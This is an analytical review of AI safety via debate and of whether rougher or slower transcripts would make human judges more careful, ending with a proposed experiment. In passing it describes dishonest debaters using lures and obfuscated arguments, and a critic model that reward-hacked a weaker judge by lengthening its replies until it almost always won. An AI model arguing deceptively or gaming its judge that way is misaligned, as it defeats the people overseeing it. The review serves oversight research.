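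Other researchers have made the chatbot itself harder to use. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with no chatbot, with an ordinary one, and with six altered ones. One altered chatbot required a prompt of at least 20 words, and another required a draft answer before it would reply. A third showed its reply only while the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard, and a fourth showed it for only 15 seconds at a time. The last two replied with only a single sentence or only questions.

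All six altered chatbots made people feel more strongly that the writing was their own, but they also made the work harder and slower. A paragraph took a little over three minutes with the ordinary chatbot, and the 20-word minimum more than doubled that time. On average, each altered chatbot was slower than writing with no AI, which removes much of the reason to use one. People remembered their paragraphs better with most of the obstacles, especially when the chatbot only asked questions. Average recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with the questioning one and 0.88 with no AI.

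Some participants found ways around the obstacles. To reach 20 words, one added strings of repeated letters to the prompt and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Others adapted more usefully, for example by breaking a large request into small ones. Chen and Gero had also tried designs similar to hard-to-read fonts, with randomly mixed capital letters and text that shook on the screen. They dropped these before the experiment because people could hardly read the replies, let alone use them.

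In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) gave users more choice. To send a short prompt for a story, users had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times, and each extra word shortened the task. The 29 participants wrote longer prompts and felt that the stories were more their own, but also reported more effort and frustration. Everyone used the ordinary version first, so practice may account for some of the difference. Neither study tested whether people caught errors in what the AI wrote. A stronger sense of ownership might make people check a text more carefully or defend it more stubbornly.

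*Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026) was inspired by the 2007 font experiments. Six designers used versions of an AI idea-generating tool that hid every second word of its suggestions, revealed the text slowly, word by word, or described its idea in a cryptic metaphor. Some enjoyed this, and picked out keywords from the broken text or came up with their own ideas while they waited. One already skimmed AI text for keywords and barely noticed the missing words. Another, who had copied the AI's ideas word for word when they appeared normally, called the obstacles "just annoying" and rejected all of them. The study is tiny, and everyone used the versions in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. But it suggests a problem with any obstacle that users can refuse, since the person who relied on the AI most was among the least willing to be slowed down.

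## Would a rougher or slower debate transcript make judges more careful?

Whether harder or slower reading would help the judge of an AI debate depends on how debate is supposed to work and why judges go wrong.

### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train AI systems whose answers people can't check directly. It has five steps:

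1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In one example from "AI safety via debate", a judge asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, rather than compare every destination in the world.

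Counting primes shows how far this can go. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to about a million (2²⁰) and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, so the judge can catch an error in a count covering a million numbers by doing some addition and one small test.

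Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this for idealised debaters who never make mistakes. By judging such a debate, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

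With real people and real AI systems, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues think experiments should test this claim, and they say it might fail when the judge already believes the lie. The false answer is then a lure, like 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, and the honest debater starts at a disadvantage. Belief bias adds to the problem, and they cite mixed evidence that time pressure affects it, so it's reasonable to hope that a judge who slows down will be less biased.

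### What judges did in the experiments of 2022 to 2024

An early study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), found no benefit for judges who read one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. They worked against a visible timer, and when it ran out, the text and arguments disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), gave each side a reply, again with a timer, and found no benefit either.

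*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not read the text, a science-fiction story, and had to rely on the debaters' arguments and on short quotations they knew were genuine. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, who stood in for capable future AI systems. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. They picked the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates, compared with 74 percent of cases when they dealt with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the AI model GPT-4 did the arguing, debate was no better than a single adviser: judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with an adviser.

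*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a benefit with AI debaters on the same kind of question. The debaters drafted 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with a single adviser, and 60 percent with no help.

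Both teams reviewed the wrong verdicts to work out their causes. A verdict could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in a debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
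| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | – |
| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% |

The percentages in the first column come from only 24 wrong verdicts, so the 29 percent is seven people's mistakes. Even so, the most common problem in both experiments was that the honest debater argued badly, and changing the judge's reading conditions would not fix that. In the Khan experiment, the error rate was 12 percent, and inattention and false intuitions together played a part in at most 30 percent of the errors. Preventing all the errors in which they played a part would raise accuracy by less than four percentage points.

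These experiments probably understate the danger of lures, though. The stories were obscure fiction, so judges seldom had an opinion beforehand. In the Michael experiment, their opening estimates were between 45 and 55 percent in nine out of ten debates.

### Judges who start with the wrong answer

Later experiments used questions on which people already have beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge whether claims about the disease were true. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while a single adviser left it about the same (61.4 percent before, 60.0 after). Each task took about 11 minutes.

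Debate helped least among judges who were confident in a wrong answer, which is where lures are the greatest worry. Of the judges who started with a wrong answer but weren't sure of it, 62 percent switched to the right one, compared with 33 percent of those who were more than 70 percent sure. Only 13 percent of judges who started out sure of the right answer changed their minds.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will readily accept that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research on such planes. The true answer, that the policy restricted an existing market, sounds wrong to them. Each judge read one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to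 100 words. At about 240 words a minute, a full-length debate takes two and a half minutes to read.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent afterwards, but didn't improve with a single adviser. The percentages seem to come from 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. This is good evidence that a short debate can correct false beliefs. But 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than tossing a coin, so these judges still had a lot of room to be more careful.

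Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read and judge a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. To make the false answer tempting, they used the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story had accused most often. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, so on average they did little better than chance. Rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding also moved verdicts towards whichever side used them.

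Speaking order may not explain the whole gap between 63 and 41 percent. There were only four mystery stories, and the honest side spoke first in the same two every time. If those two happened to be easier, the result would look the same.

### Experiments close to a test of presentation

No published experiment seems to have varied the typeface of a debate transcript, the time judges must spend on it, or a wait before the verdict. In one of the experiments that come close, Liu and colleagues showed judges the debate one turn at a time and made them wait a minimum time before moving on. All the judges read this way, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Their modest accuracy suggests that an enforced reading pace isn't enough to make judges accurate.

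Khan and colleagues compared judges who read a finished transcript with judges who could comment or ask questions after each round of the debate. The interactive judges were necessarily slower and more involved, but the two groups were equally accurate. In earlier trials, the team also varied the length of the arguments from about 100 words to more than 300. Accuracy stayed between 86 and 92 percent in all their trials of finished transcripts, although these trials are only roughly comparable because they used different questions. Over half of the judges who answered a survey said longer arguments were easier to judge.

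The experiments with timers suggest that rushing might do harm, because debate didn't help under a time limit but did help in later studies without one. However, the later studies also hid the text from the judges and allowed more rounds of debate, so the timer may not have caused the difference.

### The case for a harder-to-read transcript

The argument for printing a transcript in grey italics needs all of these statements to be true:

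1. Judges often go wrong because they trust an intuitive false answer.
2. Poor print makes them trust that answer less.
3. They respond by examining the arguments more closely.
4. Closer examination leads them to the right answer.
5. Poor print doesn't hurt the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

The detective story and supersonic airliner examples support the claim about false intuitions. It is hard to say how often questions prompt false intuitions in practice, but people will want AI help most on questions where their intuitions are unreliable.

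The evidence that poor print makes people doubt their answers is much weaker. On reasoning problems, it did not make people less sure of the answer they had thought of, and it raised CRT scores by at most 1.7 percentage points per question, if at all. A debate might make judges doubt more because it keeps an alternative answer in front of them, but it does this in any font.

A judge who does feel doubt also has to doubt the right thing. When the truth is surprising, the wrong answer appeals partly because of the judge's own intuitions, while the argument for the truth is only in the transcript. People tend to believe hard-to-read statements less, so poor print could weaken the only thing that might change the judge's mind.

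Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge initially gives the true answer a 30 percent chance of being right, which is odds of 3 to 7. A good debate in clear type favours the truth by 4 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 12 to 7, or 63 percent, and the judge picks the truth. Now suppose poor print makes the judge give the whole debate less weight, so that it favours the truth by only 2 to 1. The odds become 6 to 7, or 46 percent, and the judge picks the false answer.

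The font treated both debaters equally in this example and still changed the verdict. If the judge had started with no opinion, the loss of credibility would not have mattered, because the judge must choose one side and the truth would still be ahead by 2 to 1. If the judge had started out 70 percent confident in the truth, they would have picked it with either font. So a general loss of trust hurts judges on questions where the truth is counterintuitive, which are the questions the font is supposed to help with.

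### Why a debate is unlike a maths puzzle

Even if a judge does become more careful, that may not be enough to get the answer right. Care can be enough on the CRT because each question contains everything a person needs, and some people solved all three problems after a hint that the tempting answers were wrong. But a judge who has never read the story, or doesn't know what American policy on supersonic aircraft was, can't work out the answer by thinking longer. In the Khan experiment, people without a transcript were right only 60 percent of the time. They needed evidence from the debaters, and if an honest debater picks the wrong quotation, even a careful judge won't have that evidence.

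Debate resembles the CRT more closely when the debaters have narrowed the dispute to one small point. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. By the end, the debaters agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree on whether the object is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that weak judges benefit more from this kind of narrowing than from two sides trying to persuade them.

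At that point careful reading does matter, and the judge has to keep track of exact words and compare them across statements. A hard-to-read font probably wouldn't help someone check a step in an argument. Poor print made proofreaders worse at finding typing errors, and it brought no benefit in the largest study of syllogisms.

Poor print could also hurt one debater more than the other. Suppose a judge has a 98 percent chance of following each step of an argument in clear type and a 95 percent chance in poor type. The chance of following the whole argument then falls from 96 to 90 percent if it has two steps, and from 82 to 60 percent if it has ten. The same font would therefore hurt the side with the longer or subtler case far more.

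Sometimes that side will be the dishonest one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest side builds a long, complicated chain of reasoning and the honest side can't find a short rebuttal. Tired readers might dismiss such a chain, which would help the honest side. They might also accept it because it looks thorough, or miss the one faulty step when the honest debater points to it. Nobody knows which of these would happen more often. When the truth is surprising, however, the honest side usually has more explaining to do, so a harder-to-read transcript seems more likely to hurt that side.

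Debaters would also adapt to the font. Training rewards whatever wins, so if judges read grey italics, debaters would probably learn to write short, familiar sentences that are still easy to read, even though surprising truths are often hard to express that way.

A hard-to-read font would also exclude some judges with poor eyesight or dyslexia. Many others could avoid it by enlarging the text or pasting it into another program, so the judges who still struggled might be those who didn't know how to do that.

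### Ways of slowing the judge down

There are ways to slow a judge down without making the text harder to read, and some of them give the judge a specific task. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

The simplest way to slow judges down is to make them wait before giving a verdict, but little evidence supports it. Forced waits didn't help people answer reasoning questions, and they reduced reliance on wrong AI advice only when they came before the advice. Once the debate is over, a judge already has a view and may spend the wait defending it.

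Requiring an extra round of debate is more promising. In the Michael experiment, six of the 24 wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, and two came from judges who stopped as soon as they changed their minds, before either debater could respond. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges continue for at least one more round in both situations, but nobody has tested this. If it had corrected all eight errors, accuracy would have risen from 84 to about 90 percent. This is an upper limit, because some of those judges would still have been wrong, and some judges with right answers could change their minds after an extra round. The experiment also took off points for each extra round, so judges elsewhere may be less hasty.

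Judges could also write down a provisional verdict before the last speech. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both asked every judge for an answer and a confidence rating before the debate, and the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment gave new probabilities at every turn. None of these experiments had a group that skipped this step, so they can't show whether it helps. It might make judges notice when a speech has changed their view, or make them reluctant to change it. When people answered reasoning questions without advice, giving a first answer didn't improve their final one.

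Early verdicts could also help pick out debates for a second judge to review. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate isn't working if, at the end, each new statement still swings the judge to the other side. Asking for the judge's opinion after each speech would show when this happens.

Showing one argument at a time would stop judges from skimming to the end, but it would make the two sides' arguments harder to compare. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges who see only a few statements at once would make more mistakes. If the effect of speaking order in the detective stories is real, reading strictly in sequence might also strengthen it. Letting judges look back at earlier turns would probably reduce these problems.

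Finally, the debate rules could require the judge to state the losing side's best point and explain why it fails. This fits the evidence better than the other measures because it makes the judge consider the answer they are about to reject. People who give the tempting wrong answer mostly report that they never thought of another one. Requiring people to write a reason for each answer also produced a small gain on reasoning questions, though they took more than four times as long.

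The debate experiments offer only indirect support. Rahman and colleagues required a written justification from everyone, so they couldn't measure its effect. In the detective study, 242 judges explained their verdicts, and those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this doesn't prove that directing people to physical evidence would help. The judges who focused on it may have been better at detective stories, or may have read a story with clearer physical evidence.

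The extra time that slower judging takes could also be spent on other things, such as adding judges. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Carro and colleagues found that groups using this kind of weighted vote were right 65.3 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 57.6 percent for single judges, though the groups were also more accurate than single judges before the debate. Letting judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy. If a required statement doubles the time a judge takes, it should help at least as much as a second judge would.

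### When the judge is a language model

Many developers use a language model as the judge because human time is expensive. A font has no effect on a model that receives the transcript as a string of characters, so the nearest equivalent to bad print would be typing errors or scrambled words. There also seem to be no experiments that add such noise to debate transcripts. There's little reason to expect a benefit, because noise would remove information without adding any.

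Models do respond to style, mostly in unhelpful ways. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges preferred longer arguments, even when these were worse, and sometimes changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. These weaknesses shrink in better models but don't disappear. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), changing the order changed the weakest model's verdict in 32 percent of cases and the strongest models' verdicts in 12 to 15 percent. The measured influence of meaningless padding on the verdict fell from 0.55 to about 0.13.

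Training can turn such a preference into a serious fault. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic that attacks the solutions. Without a length limit, the critic's replies kept getting longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. With a limit of up to 150 words, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than they did without a critic. Accuracy reached 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for training without a critic and 77.3 percent for training on the true answers. Developers therefore already have a good reason to control the form of a transcript, but the change that helped here was shortening it.

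Giving the judge more text to read doesn't reliably help either. In the Khan experiment, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got worse as the debate went on. Removing the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles made no measurable difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), most larger models rated debate speeches only slightly better when they reasoned step by step.

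How the judge uses the criticism seems to matter more than how long the judge spends on it. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Debate helped in three of them. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. It resembles the evidence on people, who gain little from extra time unless they use it to check something.

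Results for human judges may not hold for model judges. In the Carro study, debate raised one model judge's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Another's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Combining verdicts from several copies of one model also helps much less than combining verdicts from several people, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

### An experiment that could settle the question

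The open questions about human judges are easy to test. Each judge would read a debate in one of four randomly chosen conditions:

- Plain: clear type, read at the judge's own pace.
- Rough: the same transcript in type that readers find legible with effort.
- Delayed: clear type, but judges can't give a verdict until they have waited for as long as the rough type slows people down, measured in a pilot.
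- Reasons: clear type, and before the verdict judges write down the losing side's best point and why it fails.

The delayed condition shows whether any benefit of rough type comes from the extra time alone. Researchers should also record judges' confidence, how long they take, and how many quit. Scoring everyone who quits as having guessed would keep rough type from looking helpful merely because the least motivated judges dropped out.

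Before the experiment, a separate group would see only the questions and the two possible answers. The truth is intuitive when most of them pick the true answer and counterintuitive when most pick the false one. The experiment needs many questions of each kind, at least a hundred in total, so that a few easy ones can't distort the result as they may have done with the four detective stories. For each question, the honest side should speak first for half of the judges and second for the rest.

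Scoring the two kinds of question separately makes it possible to tell carefulness from other changes:

| Accuracy on intuitive truths | Accuracy on counterintuitive truths | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Higher | Judges examined the arguments more closely |
| Lower | Higher | Judges distrusted whatever seemed obvious |
| Same | Lower | Judges gave the debate less weight and kept their first view |
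| Lower | Lower | Judges were tired, confused or guessing |

An overall average would hide most of this. If half the questions had counterintuitive correct answers, a font that raised accuracy by five points on those and lowered it by five on the rest would leave the average unchanged.

The number of judges depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5 percent threshold, each condition needs about

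*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent judgments. For a rise from 75 to 80 percent, that is 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 1,090. For a rise from 75 to 77 percent, it is about 7,150, because the gap is squared and dividing by a much smaller number gives a much larger result. With 92 judges per condition, about as many as in the Carro debate group, an experiment would reliably detect only a difference of around 20 points.

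Detecting a five-point rise for each kind of question would take about 8,700 judgments, because four conditions and two kinds of question make eight groups. At 11 minutes each, as in the COVID-19 study, that is about 1,600 hours of reading, or roughly $29,000 at the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid their judges. Detecting a two-point rise would take about 57,000 judgments and cost around $190,000.

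These figures are minimums. Comparing three conditions with the plain one on two kinds of question takes six tests, and a threshold strict enough to allow for that raises the numbers by about half. The figures also hold only if the judgments are independent. A person who is careless once is more likely to be careless again, so if each person judges eight debates and each person's verdicts are correlated at 0.1, the researchers need about 1.7 times as many judgments.

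If money is short, the rough-type condition is the best one to drop. The pooled CRT data are consistent with a gain of at most 1.7 points, and detecting a gain that size would take nearly 10,000 judgments per group. Requiring judges to state the loser's best point is more likely to produce a detectable effect. A null result would also be more informative, because judges would have to do what rough type is only supposed to encourage.
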